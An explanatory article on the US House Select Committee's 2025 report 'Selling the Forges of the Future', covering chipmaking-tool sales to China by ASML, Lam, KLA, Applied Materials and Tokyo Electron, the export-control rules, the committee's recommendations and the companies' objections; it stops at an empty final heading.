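# "Selling the Forges of the Future": the 2025 House report on chipmaking-tool sales to China and the objections to it

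## The report, the machines and the export rules of October 2025

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published on 7 October 2025, is a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party about China's purchases of chipmaking machines. The committee found that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies had sold China $38 billion of chipmaking tools and services in 2024. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. It called for much broader export bans, and for the US to impose its own rules on companies in allied countries if their governments would not agree to the bans.

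### The committee and its question

The committee's full name is the Select Committee on the Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. Congress set it up to investigate economic, technological, security and ideological threats from China's ruling party and to recommend policy. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired it during the inquiry, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was its senior Democrat. They led the inquiry together, and both backed the report in the press release, *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025).

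The lawmakers had opened the inquiry in November 2024 with the committee's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024), which went to all five companies. They wanted to know how many tools were reaching China and how far those tools explained its rapid build-up of chip factories. They asked each company for its Chinese revenue by year, including how much came from state-owned buyers and how much from companies on US government lists. They also asked for the top 30 Chinese customers, every US export licence application since January 2021, the number of machines shipped of each model, and the most advanced chips each model could make.

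In the letters, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote that tighter export controls and a thriving tool industry were compatible. The committee had therefore taken a position before any company answered, but that does not make the figures wrong, since the companies supplied them.

### What the machines do

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on silicon discs called wafers. For each layer, a deposition tool first lays down a thin film. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Developing the coating uncovers part of the film, which an etching tool then cuts away. Cleaning tools remove the residue, and inspection tools look for defects and check that the new layer lines up with the one below. The fab repeats this cycle many times, and making a single chip requires more than a hundred different pieces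 of equipment.

A modern memory chip stores each bit of data in a tiny capacitor. To make one, an etching tool must cut a hole less than 40 nanometres (nm) across and more than thirty times as deep as it is wide. A deposition tool must then line the hole evenly with insulator. Inspection tools for advanced production find defects of 21 nm or less. These figures come from *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

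Of the five toolmakers, ASML, of the Netherlands, makes mainly lithography machines and holds about 83% of that market. It has no American competitor in lithography, and its rivals Canon and Nikon sell mostly machines for making older kinds of chip. KLA, an American company, specialises in inspection and measurement. Lam Research, also American, makes etching, deposition and cleaning tools. Tokyo Electron, of Japan, makes these too, as well as machines that coat and develop the light-sensitive layer. Applied Materials, the third American company, sells in most segments other than lithography and coating. Lam, Applied and Tokyo Electron therefore compete directly, and a rule that binds only the American companies can shift sales to Tokyo Electron.

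The House Select Committee on the CCP estimated that the five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market. It compared their combined revenue of $97.5 billion with a 2024 industry total of $117.1 billion from SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association. The $97.5 billion seems to include income from servicing, while SEMI counts equipment billings, so the companies' share of tool sales alone may be somewhat lower.

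A ban on servicing affects machines that China already owns, because fabs rely on the toolmakers to maintain them. Fabs also rely on the toolmakers for newer machines, and a fab that loses this support cannot keep its production lines commercially competitive.

### Classes of chip and kinds of light

The industry ranks chips by node, a generation of technology named in nanometres, where a smaller number means a more advanced chip. The committee sorted them into three classes:

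| Class | Logic chips (processors) | NAND (storage memory) | DRAM (working memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 16/14 nm and below | 128 layers or more | roughly 18 nm and below |
| Foundational | above 16/14 nm, up to 40 nm | – | – |
| Legacy | above 40 nm | below 128 layers | above 18 nm |

The 16/14 nm line follows US export policy. Chipmakers switched from flat to raised transistors at about that point, China has little capacity below it, and artificial intelligence processors need that level of technology. The 18 nm line for DRAM is a looser measure. BIS dropped it from its own definition in December 2024 because makers could fit in more memory by rearranging or stacking the cells without crossing it. BIS now uses cell size and memory density. Cars, industrial machinery and weapons still use "legacy" chips.

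Lithography largely determines how fine a pattern a fab can print. BIS calculates the smallest feature a machine can resolve as 0.25 times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. With air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture reaches about 0.93 and the formula gives 52 nm. Immersion DUV machines use water instead of air, which raises the aperture to about 1.35 and lowers the result to 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and have a standard aperture of 0.33, which gives about 10 nm. EUV is the newer technology. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Dutch government has kept all of them out of China.

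A machine that resolves 36 nm can still make a "7 nm" chip, because the node name doesn't refer to the width of any line and a fab can split one dense pattern across several exposures. Each exposure must align almost exactly with the last, so BIS bases its controls on alignment accuracy. Its strictest controls cover immersion machines that align to 1.5 nm or better, and narrower ones cover those between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors were off limits to all of China by late 2023. The older NXT:1970i and 1980i, which can also reach 7 nm but less efficiently, were off limits only to particular fabs.

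### The rules in force

A country-wide control covers sales of a tool to any buyer in China. In October 2025 the United States had such controls on somewhat more than three dozen types of tool, all useful only for advanced chips. BIS kept the controls narrow to hold back advanced production without disrupting the ordinary chip trade much, and it conceded that narrow rules are more complicated than broad ones. Japan and the Netherlands had issued similar controls after American diplomacy.

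An entity-based control covers only named buyers or particular fabs. Its main instrument is the Entity List, on which BIS places organisations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explained the effect in *U.S. Government Authorization Now Required for Certain Business with SMIC*, after BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020. Anyone who sends the listed company an item under US export jurisdiction, which covers nearly all American goods, software and technology, needs a licence, which BIS can still grant. A related rule covers any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, listed or not. The memory maker CXMT was the most prominent unlisted one. Americans also need a licence to service machines in such fabs. Shortly before the report came out, BIS extended each listing to any company at least 50% owned by a listed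 one.

The committee's term "restricted company" covers more than the Entity List. It also includes companies on two other US lists of companies with military links, along with known affiliates. The Treasury's list limits investment, and the Defense Department's identifies companies with ties to China's military. A sale to a restricted company may therefore not need an export licence.

The United States controls foreign-made tools through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 BIS wrote two new versions for chipmaking tools, one for tools on the country-wide list and one for a broader range of tools bound for specially marked companies on the Entity List. Under both, a tool qualifies if it contains a single chip from a plant that uses American equipment. BIS presumes that every chip in the world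 comes from such a plant, and nearly every complex tool contains a chip, so on paper nearly every complex tool qualifies.

BIS then exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, reasoning that their governments can control the tools themselves. The exemption depends largely on where the goods are shipped from. For example, a Japanese company needs an American licence to ship certain tools to a marked Chinese fab from Malaysia, but not from Japan.

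### One etching tool, four sales

The effect is easiest to see with node-agnostic tools, which fabs need for both advanced and older chips. The deep-hole etcher described above is one. Until December 2024, the American country-wide list covered some of these etchers. BIS then moved them to a separate category because fabs also use them for less advanced chips, and kept the restrictions only for certain Chinese buyers. Suppose an American company and Tokyo Electron each offer such an etcher to the same two Chinese fabs. One fab is on BIS's Entity List, and the other is unlisted and makes only older chips.

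| Sale | American licence | Japanese licence |
|---|---|---|
| US-made etcher to the listed fab | Required | Not required |
| US-made etcher to the unlisted fab | Not required | Not required |
| Tokyo Electron etcher, shipped from Japan, to the listed fab | Normally not required | Only if Japan's own rules cover that model or buyer |
| Tokyo Electron etcher, shipped from Japan, to the unlisted fab | Normally not required | Only if Japan's own rules cover that model or buyer |

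The American listing restricts the American seller but normally doesn't affect Tokyo Electron. Japan restricts some tools for some end users, but neither Japan nor the Netherlands had barred all tool sales and servicing to the companies on the American list.

The second row applies only while the unlisted fab makes only older chips. If the seller knows that the fab makes advanced ones, the sale needs a licence. BIS tells exporters to check more carefully when a new customer shares technical managers with a listed company, or when its building is physically connected to an advanced fab. These checks depend on what the seller knows or ought to know at the time, and the buyer may later move the machine or use it for other work.

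### How the committee got its figures

The investigation took 11 months. Digitimes, a technology news outlet, reported that the companies had until 1 December 2024 to answer, and that Lam missed both this deadline and an extension to 19 December. In February 2025 the two lawmakers publicly rebuked Lam in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025). In October the committee wrote that all five companies had cooperated.

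The sales data cover fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. Committee staff added Chinese corporate records and published sources, and the two leaders corresponded privately with the Japanese and Dutch ambassadors. At several stages, staff sent each company a summary of the findings and recommendations that concerned it and offered a meeting. The committee says staff incorporated the companies' comments "where appropriate". It assumed that the companies' data were accurate and described no audit.

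The companies' fiscal years end at different times, and one company supplied calendar-year figures instead, so the "2024" totals combine periods that only partly overlap. The committee converted all euros at $1.14 and all yen at $0.0071, whatever the year. This keeps currency swings out of the growth rates but shifts the dollar totals. The euro averaged about $1.08 in 2024, so ASML's sales for that year look about 5% larger than they would at that rate. The committee estimated some full-year 2025 figures by scaling up data from a few months. Applied Materials counted its restricted customers as of November 2024 and excluded affiliates, while the others counted theirs as of February 2025 and included affiliates, so the committee left Applied out of some combined totals.

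The larger difficulty is that outsiders cannot check most of the customer-level figures, because the footnotes cite "Documents on File with the Select Committee", which are not public. This matters in at least one place, where the main text and its footnote disagree. The text gives a 56% fall between 2022 and 2024 in the three American companies' sales to customers already restricted at the time, while the footnote gives a 16% rise. The footnote is probably wrong, since the text also shows these sales falling from 3.4% to 1.5% of revenue, which fits the 56% figure, but only someone with the files could confirm this.

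The committee stated that it had not looked for illegal conduct or assessed whether the companies had complied with export law, and that it was not claiming that any of them had violated American, Dutch or Japanese law. A Reuters story carried by ARY News, *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, described the purchases as made "without breaking the law". That goes slightly further than the committee did, since it had not assessed compliance. Each company told the committee that it complied fully with the export controls that applied to it, or had sufficient procedures to do so.

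## The committee's case: what was sold, to whom, and what should be banned

The committee objects to the export rules themselves, whether or not anyone broke them, and starts with how much chipmaking equipment they let companies sell to China.

### A $38 billion trade, mostly with state-owned buyers

The five toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Over the same two years, China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about a quarter to 39%. Tokyo Electron relied on China most, getting 44% of its revenue there. The House Select Committee on the CCP put the share at 42% for Lam, 41% for KLA, and 36% each for ASML and Applied Materials.

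State-owned buyers account for all of the growth. They spent $9.5 billion in 2022, which was 42% of the five companies' Chinese revenue, and $26.2 billion in 2024, which was 69%. Subtracting these sums from the totals shows that spending by all other Chinese customers fell from roughly $13 billion to $12 billion. The committee counted a buyer as state-owned if the Chinese government ultimately owned at least 50.1% of it, based on the toolmakers' reports. It concluded that anyone who supplies China's chip industry will end up supplying firms under the Communist Party's direct command. But we can't tell from ownership what a particular fab makes or who buys its chips, so the committee's case depends heavily on its evidence about individual customers.

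Some of the toolmakers had a less alarming explanation for the surge, which the committee put in a footnote. When chipmakers outside China cut their spending in 2023, the toolmakers made up the lost revenue by shipping backlogged orders to China. ASML's later results fit this account, since China supplied only 24% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Still, the three American companies' combined Chinese revenue was $19 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research* page.

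The committee also argued that the toolmakers could do without these sales. It quoted Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said that if China were shut out, chipmakers would build the fabs elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made a similar point. But both men spoke in late 2022, before China's share of sales had climbed so far.

### Five shared customers and the Huawei network

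Eight companies were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024. Five of them were restricted companies, and the committee tied all five to Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design company that has been under broad American export controls for years.

| Company | On the Entity List since | Alleged tie to Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC (Beijing) | December 2020 | SMIC makes Huawei's chips, including 7 nm ones by 2023 |
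| YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND memory | December 2022 | Works with Huawei, according to the committee |
| SwaySure | December 2024 | Former Huawei executives reportedly run it |
| Pengxinxu | December 2024 | Shares a state owner with a known Huawei fab |
| SiEn (Qingdao) | December 2024 | Huawei held serious talks about investing in it |

The evidence is strongest for SMIC and YMTC, which are also on the Defense Department's list of military-linked companies. BIS added YMTC to its Entity List because the company might pass American technology to Hikvision, whose cameras the Chinese state uses to monitor Uyghurs. The committee's military argument is about "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese armed forces' term for using artificial intelligence to support sensing and decisions in combat. Most of the Chinese military's AI contracts in 2023 and 2024 went to companies outside the traditional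 defence industry, which is a reason to doubt that a civilian chipmaker's chips are used only by civilians.

Much of the case against the other three predated the inquiry. In an October 2024 letter, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked the Commerce Secretary to act against them (House Select Committee on China Democrats, 2024). They relied on press reports, mostly from Bloomberg, and took some details about SwaySure from posts on a Chinese web forum and a question-and-answer site. The 2025 report added Chinese corporate records, which are better evidence of ownership.

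The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added all three companies to the Entity List that December. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) cites a "significant risk" that they would contribute to Huawei's part in a state effort to make advanced chips at home for military modernisation. The legal test for this judgement about risk is reasonable cause to believe, and BIS did not find that Huawei controlled the fabs.

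BIS listed SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker, on the same grounds. SiCarrier matters to the committee because the company wants to replace ASML and the other four toolmakers. A company owned by the Shenzhen city government's asset agency owns SiCarrier, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, as well as Pengxinwei, a Huawei fab that BIS had listed in 2022. SiCarrier's affiliates work on etching tools, optics and production chemicals, and one has reportedly built a prototype DUV lithography machine that SMIC is testing. The committee expects SiCarrier's sister fabs to use their foreign machines to speed up its development and then buy from SiCarrier instead.

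That is a forecast based largely on common ownership. The committee also overstated SiCarrier's strength when it wrote that the company had recently raised $2.8 billion for a quarter stake in one subsidiary. According to the Reuters headline the committee cited, SiCarrier was only seeking the money.

A simpler problem with lists of named companies is that they can miss affiliates. The memory maker CXMT was restricted by early 2025, but CXJD, which has the same ultimate owner, was not, and all five toolmakers sold to it. American toolmakers also kept staff in CXMT's own fabs until mid-February 2025, when new American rules led them to start withdrawing, according to TrendForce's *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025). CXMT denies any affiliation with the Chinese military and has sued to get off the Pentagon's list, according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker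 CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*.

### Two ways to count restricted buyers

The committee used two measures of how much of the trade went to restricted companies. They give very different results because the amount depends on when one checks the lists.

The narrower measure counts a sale only if the buyer was already restricted at the time. In 2024 the three American companies together made $786 million of such sales, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. These sales totaled about $5 billion, or 13% of the $38 billion, and ASML and Tokyo Electron made 84% of them.

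The wider measure counts every sale to a company that was restricted by February 2025, even if the sale came before the restriction. By this measure, restricted companies accounted for 45% of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 at four of the toolmakers, excluding Applied.

Most of the gap probably comes from the dates of the listings. A toolmaker that sold an etcher to SwaySure in 2023 was selling to an unrestricted company, but the sale counts under the wider measure because BIS listed SwaySure in December 2024, after fiscal 2024 had ended for four of the five toolmakers. The Pentagon did not list CXMT until January 2025. The 13% is therefore the better guide to how sellers treated companies they knew to be restricted, while the 45% better reflects how much equipment reached companies that Washington came to regard as dangerous. Subtracting one figure from the other gives nothing useful,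 because one covers a single year and the other covers three.

Applied's different way of counting also affects the narrower measure, because the committee included Applied's data in the American totals. Applied went by its customers' status in November 2024, so some of the $786 million may be sales it made before the buyer was listed, and sales to affiliates are missing.

The fairest comparison leaves Applied out:

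| Share of 2024 worldwide revenue | Lam and KLA | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| From buyers restricted by February 2025 | 20% | 19% |
| From buyers already restricted at the time of sale | 2% | 9% |

The American and foreign companies were about equally exposed to the wider group of buyers, but the foreign companies sold more to buyers once they were on a list. This is good evidence for the committee's claim that American listings hold back American sellers and leave Dutch and Japanese ones largely free.

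The trend over time is weaker evidence. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to already restricted buyers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, but the lists of restricted companies were also growing. YMTC became restricted only in December 2022, so steady orders from it would show up as an increase. Early data for 2025 show the two companies' sales to restricted buyers below their 2024 level but above their 2022 level. The committee said it was too soon to know whether the decline would last.

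The footnote that contradicts the 56% fall in the American companies' sales may have swapped its two definitions. It applies the fall to buyers restricted by February 2025 and a 16% rise to buyers restricted at the time of sale. Reversing the definitions makes the fall match the main text. But a 16% rise for the wider group, those restricted by February 2025, still looks small beside Lam's sales to that group, which more than doubled in one year.

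### What happened to Lam's sales

Lam received close to 4% of its worldwide revenue from already restricted buyers between 2022 and early 2025, compared with about 2% for Applied (calculated on a different basis) and 1% for KLA. The committee's more serious suggestion is about where Lam's sales went next. The second row below is the committee's totals minus its figures for already restricted buyers.

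| Lam's sales in China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| To buyers already restricted | about $1.3 billion (29% of Chinese revenue) | about $0.4 billion (7%) |
| To buyers restricted later, by February 2025 | about $0.4 billion (10%) | about $3.3 billion (52%) |
| Total | $1.7 billion (39%) | $3.7 billion (59%) |

The committee wrote that Lam "may have shifted" about $900 million of sales from restricted customers to "potential substitute entities", new companies that did the same work but that BIS had not yet listed. It repeated that it was not alleging any violation of law. To rule out growth in Lam's Chinese business as the explanation, it pointed out that the share of Lam's Chinese revenue from already restricted buyers fell by 22 percentage points, nearly matching the 20-point rise in the share from buyers restricted by February 2025.

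But that match proves little, because the second group contains the first. Sales to companies that were not yet restricted rose by about 42 points, or $2.9 billion, which is three times what Lam lost. That increase is larger than the committee's $2 billion, and most of it can't have been lost business continuing under another name.

CXMT may explain part of the rise. It was not under sanctions at the time and was buying from both Lam and Applied, according to Evertiq's *US could add CXMT to its list of sanctioned Chinese firms*. Because CXMT was restricted by February 2025, all of Lam's fiscal 2024 sales to it fall in the second row. Lam told investors in early 2024 that Chinese companies were investing steadily in DRAM, the kind of memory CXMT makes, and that Chinese spending was higher than it had expected (Statementdog, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2024 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2024)). Counterpoint Research also linked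 Lam's growth in the quarter to June 2024 to demand for memory and to Chinese spending on specialty and mature chips. An established memory maker that was expanding would produce the same pattern without replacing another customer. Substitution could still account for some of the rise, but only Lam's customer-by-customer figures would show how much, and those are in the committee's files.

### ASML's machines and SMIC's licences

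China bought a growing share of ASML's lithography machines, measured by number of units:

| Share of ASML's units sold to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry DUV and older types | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's revenue was much lower, at 36% in 2024, because China cannot buy EUV machines, which are the most expensive. The committee was interested in which models China chose. After the Dutch government restricted the newest immersion machines in late 2023, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i dropped to zero. Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese fabs can still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The buyers said the machines were for making foundational and legacy chips. The committee suspects that some will be used to make 7 nm chips, although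 how economically they could do so is disputed.

Sales to listed companies also went ahead with BIS's permission. When BIS listed SMIC in 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for tools "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below, and promised to judge everything else case by case. Two unnamed toolmakers gave the committee their records of applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates:

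| Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Pending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 | 196 |
| Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 66 |

BIS approved 57% of all the requests, and 85% of those it either approved or denied. The records don't specify the items, but the committee accepted that they were very likely not advanced tools, so BIS was following its published policy. The counts also don't include dollar values, so they are evidence that the listing let goods through, but not of how much.

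### Why the committee wants to cover all of China

The committee credits the existing controls with keeping China's advanced production small and sharply reducing American sales to listed companies. But it objects that restricting named companies leaves too many other ways to get the tools. A listed company can buy from Japan or the Netherlands, or get a licence. A new company can buy freely until BIS identifies it, and any buyer can later move a machine to another fab. The committee believes Chinese companies will help one another do these things even without shared ownership, because the party can direct or punish all of them.

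The committee's own numbers help explain why it went further than asking allies to copy the American lists. If ASML and Tokyo Electron had refused every buyer already restricted in 2024, they would have given up about $4.2 billion, or 11% of the five companies' Chinese sales. Using the longer lists of February 2025 would cover much more of the trade, but still less than half. The evidence is stronger for closing the gap between American and allied sellers than for banning sales to the rest of China. The case for the broader ban depends on accepting that distinctions between Chinese buyers cannot be maintained.

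### The nine recommendations

The second recommendation, which is central to the report, would greatly expand country-wide controls to cover any tool useful for making advanced or foundational chips. BIS would refuse licences for these tools by default. The main test would be the size of wafer a tool can process. The largest wafers are 300 mm across, and fabs use them widely for chips of about 90 nm and below and exclusively for advanced and foundational chips. A ban on every tool that can process them would therefore cover every tool on an advanced production line.

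The wafer test is attractive because it is very hard to evade. Today's country-wide controls rely on technical limits, such as how precisely a machine aligns its exposures, and a toolmaker can design a capable machine that stays just outside them. A tool redesigned to escape the wafer test would be useless to a modern fab. BIS would make exceptions only where a Chinese company already made a comparable tool in substantial quantity.

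The drawback of the ban is that it would cover the tools for many chips between 40 and 90 nm, which are legacy chips by the committee's own definition. The committee acknowledged in a footnote that the ban would affect a significant amount of legacy production. To limit the damage to global supply chains, it suggested that BIS could let toolmakers keep servicing existing legacy fabs that pose no major security risk.

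A second layer of country-wide controls would cover tools usable for both advanced and older chips that BIS already restricts for particular fabs. These include certain etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection machines and the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The wafer test would not cover all of them. The committee wanted allied governments to adopt the same bans. If they refused, BIS would impose the bans through the foreign direct product rule.

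The sixth recommendation is to restrict exports to China of crucial components for chipmaking tools. Toolmakers and their Chinese competitors often buy half or more of their parts from outside suppliers. The committee gives the example of Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that is the only supplier of ASML's critical optics. ASML has told investors that without Zeiss it would effectively be unable to do business. BIS would ask toolmakers which parts were crucial, let them answer confidentially, and update the list of restricted parts every year.

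The fifth would bar any fab in the world that uses American or allied tools from also using Chinese ones. BIS would make this a condition of exporting American tools. The committee also wanted the Commerce Department to investigate imports of Chinese tools, and it wanted tariffs that would apply to Chinese tools but not allied ones. It expects Chinese toolmakers to use state subsidies to undercut foreign rivals abroad, and it objects to their service engineers having access to fabs that contain sensitive equipment. Chinese toolmakers had only 3.2% of the world market and 14% of the Chinese market in 2023, but both shares had more than doubled since 2020.

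These three measures are meant to work together. A toolmaker improves its machines by running them in busy fabs and learning from the faults. If only a few foreign tools are banned, a Chinese company can develop replacements and test them on production lines where everything else still comes from abroad. The committee wants to force China to replace every kind of tool and many components at once, with fewer fabs to learn in. It predicted that advanced chip production in China "would grind to a halt" and that foundational production would stop growing, but it gave no timetable or model. A halt would also depend on ending the servicing of foreign machines already in Chinese fabs.

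The third recommendation covers servicing and the lists. BIS would automatically list companies that make logic chips at 45 nm and below, instead of 16/14 nm, and add CXMT. Allied companies would have to stop selling to everyone on the lists and stop servicing advanced fabs. If their governments didn't require this, BIS could issue guidance that advanced Chinese fabs have probably obtained equipment illegally or are likely to make chips illegally. Under an existing American rule, foreign engineers would then need a licence to work on the machines.

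The report first recommends using diplomacy to win allied agreement, possibly by offering lower tariffs or joint investment. Its fourth recommendation would make it harder to divert tools that could still be sold legally. Toolmakers would sell only to the final user, inspect the fabs, notify BIS of exports and fit location trackers to suitable machines. Restrictions on listed fabs would also cover their affiliates, even those less than 50% owned.

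The last three recommendations are about capacity. The committee asked Congress for more money, staff and better computer systems for BIS, and for rewards for whistleblowers, including insiders in China. It also proposed training programmes and efforts to attract foreign talent, so that the toolmakers could thrive with much less Chinese business. Witnesses at a House Foreign Affairs hearing in November 2025 also complained of staff shortages at BIS, weak enforcement and insufficient allied controls, according to Medill on the Hill's *House Committee Warns Export Control Loopholes Are Accelerating China's Chipmaking* (2025).

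## The toolmakers' objections and the evidence on them

The toolmakers said little in public when the report came out. Mark Dougherty, president of Tokyo Electron's US unit, told Reuters that the industry's sales to China had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new rules. He welcomed more coordination between the American and Japanese governments and acknowledged that Washington had not yet got the outcome it wanted. ASML and KLA declined to comment, and Applied Materials and Lam did not respond, according to the Reuters story carried by TRT Balkan, *US lawmakers call for broader bans on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025).

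Those responses did not dispute the findings. The companies' substantive objections are those that some toolmakers made privately to the committee, which recorded them in footnotes, and those that ASML made in October 2026 against the MATCH Act. That bill would press allied governments to match American controls and would apply American rules to companies from countries that did not. ASML was not replying to the report, but its arguments also bear on the committee's recommendations, which overlap with the bill.

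### Lawful sales and a backlog

Four months after the report, Applied's assurance to the committee about its compliance with export law looked weaker. BIS (2026) announced that Applied and its Korean subsidiary would pay a penalty of about $252 million for shipping ion implanters to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a licence in 2021 and 2022. An ion implanter fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, and the second-largest BIS had ever imposed.

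The buyer was SMIC. According to a BIS document in the case, the core equipment went from Applied's plant in Massachusetts to China through South Korea, while the outer enclosures came from elsewhere in Asia and left from Singapore. TrendForce, citing Reuters, put the number of illegal shipments at 56. Applied Materials (2026) blamed a misunderstanding of how the rules applied and said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without action.

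The case is not evidence against the other four companies, and the illegal shipments were small, at about $126 million. The three American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of equipment in 2024 alone, according to Chris McGuire (2025) in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that November. The objection that the trade was lawful is therefore mostly correct, but it doesn't address the committee's case for changing the law.

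The toolmakers' explanation, that the 2023–24 surge came from a backlog of orders delayed from 2021 and 2022, is more useful because it can be tested. If the backlog fully explained the surge, sales to China should have dropped sharply once it cleared.

China's share of ASML's revenue did fall in early 2025, and the company expected it to be about 20% in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. But that share can fall without a drop in sales to China if sales elsewhere grow, and demand for artificial intelligence (AI) chips was driving ASML's growth by then.

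The American companies' dollar figures fit the backlog explanation less well. Their Chinese revenue fell only slightly, from a little over $20 billion in 2024 to $19 billion in fiscal 2025. The two totals come from different sources and may not cover the same things, but they don't look like the end of a one-off surge. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also told investors in October 2026 that Chinese demand remained strong and that new fabs should support it in 2027 and beyond. The backlog probably explains some of the timing of China's purchases, but it doesn't explain why China kept buying.

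McGuire understated in his testimony how much ASML's and Tokyo Electron's total Chinese revenue grew between 2022 and 2024. He said it grew by 50%, citing the House Select Committee on the CCP, but the committee gave that figure as the growth in restricted buyers' share of the revenue. Since sales to those buyers more than tripled, the two companies' total Chinese revenue must have more than doubled.

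### What older lithography machines can make

ASML told the committee that its DUV machines could reach nodes of 3 to 5 nm only when used with advanced deposition and etching equipment. Even then, it said, the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) "would likely be economically unjustifiable".

An immersion DUV machine cannot print the finest lines of an advanced chip side by side, so the fab needs extra steps to make them. It can print some of the lines, etch the wafer, coat it again and print the rest in the gaps. It can also deposit a thin film along both sides of each printed line, remove the line and use the two walls of film as a finer pattern. The second method takes fewer exposures but more deposition and etching, which is one reason the tools for those steps matter as much as the lithography machine.

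Every extra pass costs money and gives the fab another chance to ruin the wafer. Suppose each pass spoils 1% of the chips. If a design has 20 critical layers and each is printed once, 82% of the chips will work. If each layer needs four passes, only 45% will work, and the fab will have paid for 60 more passes. Real defect rates vary by layer and fall with practice, but the losses still compound in this way.

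ASML's objection, however, was about 3 to 5 nm, while the committee's main worry about the older NXT:1980i was 7 nm. The evidence supports both positions. The committee cited a February 2024 Financial Times story whose headline said China was close to shipping 5 nm chips. In November 2025, McGuire testified that China still could not make anything better than 7 nm at scale. He thought 5 nm production without EUV machines might be impossible or would have very low yields. He believed China was probably already making some AI chips at 7 nm and would make more.

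Whether a poor yield is "unjustifiable" also depends on a company's alternatives and funding. A commercial chipmaker with access to EUV machines would have no reason to accept one, but Huawei cannot freely buy advanced chips abroad, and its suppliers have state funding. Repeated exposure costs more and produces fewer good chips, but it lets Huawei make its Ascend AI processors, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad.

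Estimates of that number for 2025 differed by a factor of four. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited an American government assessment of no more than 200,000 Ascend chips. The figures in a press report were equivalent to 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's most powerful chip at the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000 but attributed the high figure to a stockpile. It forecast a fall to around 300,000 in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM chips that feed data to an AI processor, stayed scarce.

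All these numbers were small next to American output. The committee expected US companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. On that estimate, Huawei was making about 1% to 6% as many, and the leading American chips were two to four times as powerful as Huawei's. McGuire expected the gap to widen. He calculated from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that Huawei's best chip would be 4% as powerful as Nvidia's best by the end of 2027.

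If memory is the bottleneck, as SemiAnalysis forecasts, additional DUV machines at SMIC would not produce many more finished AI processors, at least until Chinese memory makers caught up. The tools that CXMT buys for its DRAM lines could matter more in the short run. This supports the committee's view that controls must cover several kinds of equipment, but it weakens the case for treating each NXT:1980i as a source of AI chips.

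ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, raised a different objection to the MATCH Act in October 2026. He said Congress wanted to restrict eleven-year-old technology while China was already importing considerable quantities of 3 and 4 nm chips, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). The United States itself has allowed some of this trade, letting Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, as IO+ noted.

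This is a serious problem for the committee, which expected tool bans to stop the growth of Chinese military computing only if exports of advanced chips were also restricted. If China can import better chips than it can make, banning the machines does much less to limit its computing power today. The committee can reply that Washington could halt chip imports later, whereas a fab that already had the machines would keep producing. But the ban would then matter mainly after a future cutoff, and would do less about the present threat the report describes.

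Blocking sales now would also come late, because Chinese fabs bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and are thought to be running more than 300. Reducing China's current chip output would therefore depend on no longer servicing those machines. McGuire testified that China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help, and that ASML and other allied companies still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities.

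### Whether bans speed up Chinese toolmaking

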